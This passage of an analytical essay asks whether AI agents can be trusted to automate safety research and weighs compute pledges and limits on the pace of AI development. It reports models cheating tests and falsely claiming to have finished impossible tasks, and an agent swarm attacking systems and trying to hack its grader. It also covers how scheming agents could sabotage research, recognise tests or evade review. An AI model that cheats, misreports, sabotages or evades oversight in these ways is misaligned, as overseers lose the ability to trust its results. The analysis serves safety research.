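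With such a benchmark, researchers would know which tasks they can delegate and to which model. It might also expose a model that deliberately does safety research badly. frmsaul's main hope is that AI companies would compete over a public ranking, which would give them a reason to train models as hard for safety research as for coding. Some of that training would also help capabilities research, but frmsaul is not very worried about this because so much money and talent already goes into capabilities that a little more would make little difference.

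Chen and colleagues suggest ways to measure failures that have no benchmark yet. One is a tool that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and builds a realistic test for it. Another is a model that predicts which failures the next generation of AI will show, trained on the record of earlier generations. Li and colleagues' agent made poor benchmarks without detailed direction, which suggests that people would have to guide such tools closely for now.

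A benchmark for safety research could also have the problem that Chen and colleagues found with prompt injection, where agents raised the score on one test and achieved nothing on the others. Many varied tests reduce that risk, but a person has to check each one, which adds to the human share of the work. Better measures would help restricted assistants too, because a researcher with a trustworthy score needs less time to decide whether a method worked.

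Some questions may never be reducible to a metric. frmsaul's examples include which metrics are worth improving and whether a safety technique will keep working in models smarter than any that exist. Developers need an answer to the second question before they build the next model, when they don't yet have that model to test.

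## Can safety research done by agents be trusted?

Safety research extends what Carlsmith calls the safety range only if its conclusions are true. If they are wrong and nobody notices, the developer will use a system it cannot control. A developer whose research is merely slow at least knows that it isn't ready. This is the main argument for restricting the AI used in safety research. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute have made it in the most detail.

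Under one plan, each generation of agents would help make the next one safe. Agent 0 and its human colleagues would study Agent 1 and decide whether to use it. Agent 1 would then help assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence, with people handing over more of the research each time.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the risk that this plan produces research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody catches. They assume for the sake of argument that no agent is scheming. The plan could also fail because Agent 0 is scheming and sabotages the work, or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, but in the second case the researchers would know they had failed.

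### What the research has to deliver

Each round of the plan ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, given all the evidence. It could be a long report or one person's judgement. The estimated risk must be low, and it must be calibrated, meaning that if assessors put the risk at 1% for each of a hundred agents, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. If the next agent will do safety research too, the assessors must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge its work.

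Some of the tasks behind such an estimate, such as writing code for an experiment, have a clear test of success. Others have no exact rule but are still easy to judge. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what makes it show one. The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, which people judge badly.

Bowkis and colleagues think the two most important of these tasks are deciding what a measurement shows about alignment and combining many uncertain results into one probability. The first task arises because nobody can safely give a powerful AI a chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how well a good result on a substitute predicts what the powerful AI would do if it had a real chance.

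People have often done this kind of work badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test and researchers could keep trying, but a company that wrongly declares a powerful AI safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

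### Errors in single results

An agent that learns research from human feedback learns to produce work that reviewers approve of. When a task is hard to supervise, approval is a poor guide to correctness, so the errors that remain after training tend to be those that reviewers miss. Human researchers also want approval, but they haven't gone through millions of training examples that reward getting it.

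Current models produce misleading work, especially on hard tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. The testers could easily catch these cases because they knew that no honest solution existed, which a safety researcher usually doesn't know.

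Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might spot the filename, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could identify a test from its style alone.

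As agents take over more of the research, they may produce far more work than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot understand. Agents may also start to design the measures of success. A flaw in one of those measures would affect every study that tries to improve the score.

All of this gives reason to expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure the difference. Carlsmith gives another reason to expect one. Reviewers usually have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get the answer right, which makes up for some of what they can't check in the paper. They have less evidence of this about an AI, so they have to examine its work more closely.

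### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Even if every study is sound, a developer can draw the wrong conclusion when it combines them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The combined evidence looks overwhelming, but all ten papers might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

The following example puts invented numbers on the problem. Before any study, assessors think there is a 20% chance that the next agent is a schemer. Each study is a test, which an honest agent passes 90% of the time. All the tests assume that the agent cannot tell a test from real use. If that is true, a schemer passes each test 30% of the time. There is a 10% chance that it is false, in which case a schemer behaves well whenever it is tested and passes as often as an honest agent does. Overall, a schemer therefore passes any one test

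0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%

of the time. An assessor who knows this figure but treats the tests as independent will multiply the odds of scheming by 36/90, or 0.4, for each pass. After n passes the odds are

0.25 × 0.4ⁿ,

where 0.25 is the starting odds (20% against 80%). An assessor who allows for the shared assumption gets

0.25 × (0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ + 0.1).

Each passed test shrinks only the first term in the brackets, because a schemer that can't recognise tests will eventually fail one. The 0.1 remains because a schemer that can recognise tests does as well on them as an honest agent, no matter how many are run.

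| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are treated as independent | Chance of scheming given the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.4% |

After ten passes, the first assessor puts the risk at about 1 in 38,000, but the actual risk is about 1 in 41. No single study was wrong, and the assessor knew exactly how reliable each one was. If agents ran a thousand more tests of the same kind, the assessor's estimate would fall almost to zero while the actual risk stayed at 2.4%.

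Research on the assumption that the ten studies share would help much more. Cutting the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% would lower the risk after ten passes to about 0.25%. But someone would first have to notice that the studies share it.

Combining many studies by agents into one safety assessment may be difficult, because agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and methods are copied from one study to another. A group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If the next agent learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out would be wrong at once. A developer could simplify its assessment by basing it on a few key papers, but if an agent picks the papers, the developer has to trust the agent's choice.

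One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' online summary compared this to the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Analysts had estimated how often loans would default together using data from years when house prices only rose. Their models fitted that data well but failed at the same time when prices fell. Testing the models on held-out data would probably not have helped, because that data would have come from the same years.

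### Would people believe the research?

Another reader thought Bowkis and colleagues exaggerate the danger of false confidence. People will notice that some of the agents' work is bad but won't know which parts, so they will trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm from unreliable agents is lost productivity.

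That would still weaken the case for using agents. Suppose agents made safety research ten times as fast, but reviewers gave each result a quarter of the weight they would give a colleague's. The developer would then learn what it needs about 2.5 times as fast as without AI, barely faster than the 2.4 times in the earlier example with a restricted assistant.

Discounting is also safe only if the discount is large enough, and choosing its size is another judgement that is hard to supervise. A company waiting to release a product has a reason to choose a small one. Better tools might let reviewers trust more of the work. A third reader has been building an interface that lets reviewers rerun an experiment with one click and see which studies share a dataset or an assumption, but has not yet found a version worth using.

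### Sabotage

A scheming agent could sabotage the research by corrupting results or holding back its best ideas. In capabilities research, this tends to show because the new model scores badly, and the developer loses time and money looking for the reason. In safety research, a corrupted result can look like success, because a test may find no bad behaviour either when the model has none or when the test misses it.

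A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that the damage is also harder to undo. A schemer may have more reason to interfere with safety research, since that research determines how closely people will watch the schemer and its successors.

Extra reviewers protect against sabotage only if they are independent of the agent. If one copy of a model is scheming, other copies may be scheming too, so it would be a mistake to count their reviews as separate evidence. In the August 2026 study of automated safety research, copies of Claude inspected code written by other copies. This kind of review can catch carelessness and ordinary cheating, but it protects only weakly against a goal that all the copies share.

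### How much does restriction help?

A restricted assistant limits several of these problems. The researcher in the sycophancy experiment reads each draft before running it, so an early mistake doesn't become the basis for a night of further work. The researcher also has less to review. A person who chose all ten methods is more likely to know that they depend on the same assumption. If closer involvement cut the chance of a false shared assumption from 10% to 5%, the risk after ten passed tests would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%.

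Restriction also gives a scheming assistant fewer opportunities to sabotage research. The assistant cannot run code or change files, and it may not see the whole project. It can still slip a flaw into a draft or recommend the weaker of two ideas, but a person decides what to do with its output and can get a second opinion.

Developers train assistants on human feedback too, so an assistant's answers can be persuasive and wrong for the same reasons as an agent's. When an assistant offers ten ideas, the researcher doesn't see the ones it left out. If most of the field consults the same model, hundreds of careful researchers could pick up the same blind spot and mistake their agreement for independent support. Whole fields can go wrong without AI, as physics did with the aether. People also tend to approve a machine's suggestions when they are busy, as a researcher who has to approve 900 steps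 in a search would be.

A company that restricts AI only in safety research could still end up with a compromised model. Agents in capabilities research are well placed to plant hidden back doors, because they help write the code that trains the next model. Bengio gave an interview in April 2026 to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and his main request to AI companies was not to let an untrusted AI design the next generation of AI.

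How much error falls when AI assistants are restricted is therefore an empirical question, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to study it. Experimenters would take research problems that people have already solved, but too recently for the models to have seen the answers. They would give these problems to non-experts with AI help, vary how people and AI divide and review the work, and count how often each team reached the right result. One of those teams could use a restricted assistant.

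### An honest predictor

Bengio thinks his Scientist AI, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals, would be a much more trustworthy assistant. Its training does not reward answers for pleasing anyone, which should remove the pressure to be persuasive. It also has to give reasons in plain language. A part called the Explainer proposes relevant statements, and the predictor assigns each a probability before it answers, so a reader can see which statements the answer depends on.

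The safety proof by Bengio and colleagues comes down to one inequality:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Possible predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from an ideal reasoner's. R is the largest fraction of predictors in any group that would be dangerous before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that fraction. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

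Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false reassurances that are consistent with each other, and a random predictor would almost never produce them. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers. They support these low values with arguments but have not measured them in a working system. If training favoured dangerous predictors for some other reason, C could be large and the bound would provide little assurance.

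The proof covers hidden goals but not isolated honest mistakes, as LawZero acknowledges. One such mistake about whether the next agent is safe could cause a disaster. The proof also uses the ideal reasoner as its standard, and even an ideal reasoner may miss a hazard if the data contain too little about it.

An ideal predictor would allow for the assumption that the ten studies share and put the chance of scheming, given all ten results, at 2.4%. Whether a real predictor would do so depends on how well its training carries over to questions of this kind. The verified facts in its training data come mostly from mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurements, while nearly everything about people and society comes from what someone has claimed.

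Wiblin told Bengio that he could imagine the method either carrying over well to subjects such as psychology or failing there. Bengio replied that a failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be much better than a confident error, but a researcher who needs an answer would have to work it out unaided. Bengio and colleagues list the method's transfer to such subjects among the assumptions that still need testing. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same difficulty about agents, which developers can train on questions with known answers but cannot easily check on the questions that matter.

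### From predictor to agent, and the time it would take

Safety research would remain slow with a predictor that only answers questions, so its pace depends heavily on whether Bengio can turn the predictor into an agent, as he hopes to do. He told 80,000 Hours that such an agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any harmful goal that is hard to reach by luck.

The main danger he sees is that the part that chooses actions will find cases where the safety check gives the wrong answer, much as users find ways to trick a chatbot. He would therefore train one network on both jobs together, so that the agent avoids situations where the check is uncertain.

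If this works, much of the conflict between speed and trust disappears. But the published proof covers a single predictor, not an agent built from one. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact, as many would in an automated research team.

In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Wiblin (2026) says critics worry that Scientist AI may be less solid in practice than on paper and may come too late to matter. An older objection is that a system that cannot act will learn less than one that runs its own experiments. Bengio replies that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would teach, and that a system built on it could choose experiments that are both informative and safe. He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models because it reasons in a more structured way. Wiblin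 doubted this because AI companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that the companies were preoccupied with competing with one another and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

His own schedule partly supports the critics. An early safety filter, made by retraining an existing model, could come fairly soon, but the guarantees require training a model from scratch. He said the agent "might take more years than months". Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that in July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the system.

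Suppose the agent takes three years to build. On the earlier figures, restricted safety research could preserve some of a two-year lead until then if capabilities research stays at about twice its unaided pace. If that pace doubles again, the lead will run out within a year and a half. Scientist AI would then arrive in time only if somebody slowed capabilities research or companies built it much faster than LawZero can.

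### Dividing the work by how well people can check it

A developer could give agents the safety research whose results people can check and keep restricted assistants for judgements that are hard to check. Carlsmith's plan to automate experimental work first would divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic chose known failures for its August study partly because it considered research on them comparatively safe to automate.

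In the sycophancy experiment, agents would propose and run training methods, and other agents would try to reproduce the results. A person would decide whether the tests capture the behaviour that matters, look for assumptions the studies share, and estimate the remaining risk. A restricted assistant could suggest objections or find earlier work. A predictor like Bengio's would suit this role even if it never became an agent.

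The boundary is not sharp, because an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the scenarios and interpret the results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that these small choices affect the large judgements later. For each task, the developer would need to ask how anyone would find out if the answer were wrong. A training method that fails will do badly on tests the agent has never seen, but a mistaken belief about how a future system will behave may not show until that system exists.

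It is also unclear how much of the work is hard to check. A reader who works on testing robots and other physical machines told Bowkis and colleagues that the hard-to-check part is smaller than they suggest. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests cover, which replaces part of a vague judgement with a number. The reader conceded that this does not help with combining related evidence, or with systems that behave differently because someone is testing them.

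The human share depends mostly on this proportion. In the earlier worked example, people supplied 40% of the original time with restricted assistants and 5% with agents, and AI did its part 50 times faster than people. The results below assume that those figures apply to the two kinds of safety work.

| Part of the work that is hard to check | Human share | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None (agents do everything they can) | 5% | 14.5× |
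| A quarter | 14% | 6.5× |
| Half | 22.5% | 4.2× |
| Three-quarters | 31% | 3.1× |
| All (restricted assistants throughout) | 40% | 2.4× |

If half the work is hard to check, people would still put in a little over a fifth of the original time, and safety research would go about four times as fast as it would without AI. If a quarter of the original time in both fields is also spent waiting for experiments, safety research would go about 2.1 times as fast as without AI, and capabilities research about 3.2 times as fast. A two-year lead would then last about 21 months, compared with 14 months if safety researchers used restricted assistants for everything.

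These figures may overstate the benefit of the arrangement. Judgement is mostly thinking, so people might still need to spend 80% of the original time on the hard-to-check half. That would raise the overall human share to 42.5% and cut the speedup to 2.3, though using restricted assistants for all the work would then give a speedup of only about 1.6. The calculation also assumes that the amount of judgement needed stays fixed. Agents that run ten times as many experiments give people ten times as many results to interpret, so reviewers could become the bottleneck again.

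To reduce that load, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. People would then have a few studies to read closely instead of thousands. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. The new studies could score perfectly and still repeat an error that ran through all the original work, so a person would also have to check them for shared assumptions.

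Developers would eventually like to hand the hard judgements to agents as well. One approach is to train agents on similar questions with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over. Another is to break a judgement into smaller parts that people can check. In debate, for example, two AIs argue and a person rules on the point where they disagree. This suits a chain of deductions, which fails if any link fails, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to recombine them. Until a method can do this, a developer that wants a reliable assessment has to keep people on that part of the work and work at their pace.

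## Could more compute and earlier access make up the difference?

An AI company decides who gets its chips and its newest model, so it could favour its safety researchers without waiting for a new law or for its rivals. The forecaster who scored ten research areas suggested two ways to do this. A company could commit a set percentage of its compute to automated safety research, and it could apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. It could also hire more safety researchers.

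The compute proposal is for *automated* safety research, in which agents can use extra chips to run more experiments. People with restricted assistants, however, can run only as many experiments as they have time to set up and read.

### Doubling the chips

Suppose two safety teams each have ten researchers and 100 chips (the numbers are invented). An average experiment takes 24 chip-hours, so 100 chips can complete 100 experiments a day. One team uses agents, which work around the clock and keep every chip busy. On the other team, each researcher has a restricted assistant and runs five experiments a day, so the team runs 50 a day and its chips are idle half the time.

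If the company doubles the number of chips, the agents run 200 experiments a day. The researchers with restricted assistants get their results a little sooner, so perhaps each of them fits in one more experiment every other day, which raises their total from 50 to 55 a day.

| Resources | Experiments a day with restricted assistants | Experiments a day with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 researchers, 100 chips | 50 | 100 |
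| 10 researchers, 200 chips | 55 | 200 |
| 20 researchers, 100 chips | 100 | 100 |
| 20 researchers, 200 chips | 110 | 200 |

Hiring has the opposite effect. Ten more researchers double the restricted team's output, because they can use the idle chips, but they add nothing to the agents' output. With 20 researchers and 100 chips, the two teams produce the same amount. In this example, restriction slows research only when a team has more chips than its researchers can use. With 200 chips, the restricted team would need about 36 researchers to match the agents.

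If people have to check the agents' results, the time this takes limits the agents too. If a researcher can check 15 results a day, ten researchers can check 150, and the agents' other 50 go unchecked. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which considers how a US government project to build human-level AI should use automated researchers, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that making research 30 times faster could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. Anthropic has a milder version of this problem. Human code review has become the bottleneck at the company, according to The Decoder's coverage of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

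### Safety work that needs chips more than people

A restricted team can still make good use of extra chips when one human decision starts a very large computation. One example is testing for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of N independent test conversations, then with 95% confidence its true rate of misbehaviour in such conversations is below about

3/N.

If 3,000 test conversations produce no failures, a researcher can rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million such conversations and a thousand times the compute, but hardly any more of the researcher's time if a program scores the answers. The extra tests add little if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

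Repeating experiments is also a good use of compute. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the random error in the average result. In Chen and colleagues' August study, some methods passed the capability check even though they made models worse at following instructions. A larger sample would have caught these methods without help from agents.

Interpretability research can also use a great deal of compute. A researcher might train a second network to break a large model's internal activity into millions of simpler patterns, then have another model label each one. OpenAI planned work of this kind for its Superalignment team in 2023, along with automated searches for problematic behaviour. A person has to design these searches and interpret the results, but the computation in between can run for weeks.

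All of this means that extra compute helps a restricted team somewhat, with diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how one AI company divides its chips, makes a similar assumption. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share s. Starting from a 5% share, the rate of learning becomes

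½ + ½√(s / 5%)

times what it was. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. To double the rate of learning, the company would have to give safety 45% of its compute. Gan chose this formula for illustration and did not fit it to data on real research teams.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of compute for safety was OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend, over four years, a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" on aligning superintelligence. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said the team never got anything close to that amount.

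The team received its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. It could ask for more between budgets, but senior staff routinely turned those requests down. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Most said the problems got worse after he fell out with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though one said the problems had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

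The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The phrase "secured to date" suggests a fixed amount. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips and then doubled its total every year, safety's share would have fallen to 10% after one year and 1.25% after four.

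The Superalignment team had only about 25 people left when OpenAI disbanded it, but a source said that a lack of compute had held up its more ambitious ideas. A small team without research agents could therefore use more compute than this one received. The team may not have been able to use 20%, though, because it never built the automated alignment researcher that was meant to run on that much compute.

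A company can lose safety staff quickly too. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures from OpenAI in the months after Sutskever and Leike resigned, including co-founder John Schulman. Replacing researchers takes longer than reassigning unused chips, which can go to another team the same day, because a new researcher needs time to learn what the last one knew.

### What does safety get now?

Anthropic published figures for its compute use in September 2026. Safety work took about 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development took about 12%. If research uses around 70% of Anthropic's chips, safety work uses about 4% of the company's total compute.

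IT之家 reported Anthropic's caution that the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. The forecaster also judged that safety research depends less on compute than capabilities research does. But a low share could mean either that safety researchers have all the chips they can use or that managers are refusing their requests, as they did at OpenAI. To tell which, it would help if companies also published how much compute their safety researchers asked for and didn't get.

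Proposals for safety's share go much higher than 6%. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that developers devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. ptd thinks 25% is obviously not enough, but that companies might actually commit to it.

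Giving safety research more compute means taking it from other uses. Gan's example starts with 50% of chips in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, with 18 months between an AI that automates coding and one that outperforms the best human experts. If customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received over those 18 months, safety's share can rise to almost 15%, which makes safety research about a third faster. Using more of the compute early helps, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. In the example, reallocating compute this way cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk is lower to begin with. These probabilities are based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates from evidence.

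Suppose the company instead takes half of the capabilities researchers' chips and gives them to safety. By Gan's formulas, safety research would run about 1.7 times as fast, and the 18 months would become 22. By the end, the company would have a little over twice as much new safety knowledge as it would otherwise. Some of that gain comes from the delay, which would also benefit a restricted team.

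### A month's head start

Giving safety researchers each new model a month early requires no extra chips. It helps them in relative terms by making capabilities researchers wait. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and each makes research 30% faster. Capabilities researchers would work with the old model for one month in three and get about 8% less done. If new models came every month, capabilities researchers would always be one model behind.

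Safety researchers with restricted assistants would gain less from the new model itself. It might suggest better ideas and write code with fewer mistakes, but the researchers would still need time to read and decide. In a month of 20 working days, the ten researchers in the earlier example would run about 1,000 experiments on their original 100 chips. Agents working every day on the same chips would run about 3,000. If the company also lent each team ten times as many chips, the agents could run 30,000 experiments and the restricted team perhaps 1,100. Early access would therefore help safety research most if it came with extra compute and agents that can use it, although nobody could read 30,000 results carefully.

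Without preparation, safety teams could spend much of the month deciding what to do with the new model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that they compile research agendas and experimental protocols before automated researchers arrive. The forecaster wants people to write detailed proposals now for the same reason.

Agents running on a new model are also risky because nobody knows the model well yet. Giving safety research a month's head start with the model would mean using it for some of the work in which sabotage is hardest to notice, when the developer has had the least time to test it. A cautious company might therefore spend the first weeks testing the new model with help from older ones. Teams with restricted assistants can do much of this testing, which could let them find problems before agents running on the model start to build its successor. Anthropic has announced a shorter wait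 of 14 days as an experiment.

### Safety tools that help capabilities research

Tools built for safety research can also speed up capabilities research. An agent that can run a sycophancy experiment overnight can probably run a capabilities experiment too, because the daily work in the two fields is similar. The forecaster acknowledges that this is a significant risk but still expects such tools to help safety research much more than capabilities research.

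Even so, that might not be enough, because capabilities research is faster to begin with. In the earlier example, safety research runs at 1.5 times its unaided pace, capabilities research runs at 3.2 times, and a two-year lead lasts 14 months. If a new tool made safety research a third faster, its pace would rise to 2.0 times, but the effect on the lead would depend on how much the tool also helped capabilities research.

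| Gain in capabilities research | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| 10% | 16 months |
| 20% | 13 months |

A tool that helped safety research by 33% and capabilities research by 20% would leave the company worse off than having no tool. This favours specialised tools over general ones. A better test for deception has fewer uses in capabilities research than a better research agent, and a restricted team can also use the test.

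The same problem complicates promising compute to safety research. Gan finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of its compute to safety before it knows how productive that research will be, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

### What counts as safety compute?

A company that has promised safety a fixed share of its compute can meet the promise by relabelling work it was going to do anyway. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of what a company might disclose, in which 4% of compute goes to research that does little to advance capabilities and another 4% goes to classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. If the company counts both as safety, its safety share doubles to 8%, even though it runs no more experiments than before.

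Dean and Larsen want companies to log what every chip is doing and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor to verify it. They would count any work that advances capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that many cases are hard to classify. Their rule stops a company from passing off a better product as safety research, but it could also discourage useful work. A method like RLHF would count against the company's safety share, so managers might prefer less useful projects that look more purely like safety research.

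The audit would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. A company could still misclassify its work or use chips outside the audited system. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, the error could be larger than the entire 4% that goes to safety-type research in their example. With that much error, an audit could confirm a move from 4% to 25%, but not one from 4% to 6%.

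Still, chips are easier to count than most of what goes into research. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*) and plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor measures like this one. Regular monitoring would be much better than a figure for one week in July, which might not have been typical.

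### A share of a growing total

If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, safety and capabilities teams that each keep a constant share of it will have 16 times as many chips after two years. The capabilities team's agents can use the extra chips. The restricted safety team in the earlier example would go from 100 chips to 1,600, but its ten researchers would still run only around 55 experiments a day, plus whatever large evaluations they could think of. To use the rest of the chips, the company would have to keep hiring or let agents do more of the work.

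A company's promise also covers only its own chips. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Giving safety a fifth of OpenAI's chips would have meant 2–3% of the world's total. A rival that spends nothing on safety could add that much compute to its capabilities research as the total grows. The more careful company could publish its safety methods, as Chen and colleagues did with theirs, but it couldn't make the rival use them.

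## Could the automation of capabilities research be slowed?

Slowing capabilities research can also help safety research catch up. A company can set its own limits, or a country can impose them on all its companies by law. In autumn 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for such limits, and Anthropic adopted two modest ones itself.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons to pace AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that progress would outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack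 the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He believes a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or dangerous agents. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks they could greatly reduce the risk if they had another year or two to spend on alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability.

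### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also limit the speed of development in two ways. First, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the government could block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Second, companies could not use a much more capable new model for capabilities research until a set time after its training.

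Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's reasoning for a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could lengthen substantially. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and nobody proposes to ban that. At the other extreme, models would build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two.

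Anthropic is now trying a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

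On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should give people more power over their lives, and that people can keep that power only if AI doesn't get too far ahead of them. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

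OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it leaves out much of what makes an AI dangerous. Training a model to work as an agent can make it far more able without making it any better at predicting text. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how AI compares with people, since language models already predict the next word better than people do.

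The proposal closely resembles Carlsmith's rule that a developer must keep its capability frontier within its safety range. Perplexity would give a rough measure of the frontier, but Altman and Brockman offer no comparable measure of the safety range. They do think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

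### What a waiting period costs

While the new model waits, capabilities researchers carry on with the previous one. They lose only the difference between the two. If the wait lasts w days and research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old, the loss in days is

w × (1 − 1/g).

If the new model makes researchers 20% more productive (g = 1.2), the work they do in 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. They would lose 12.5 days in a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's proposed range. The 20% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

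| Productivity advantage of the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 25 |
| 100% | 7 | 37.5 |

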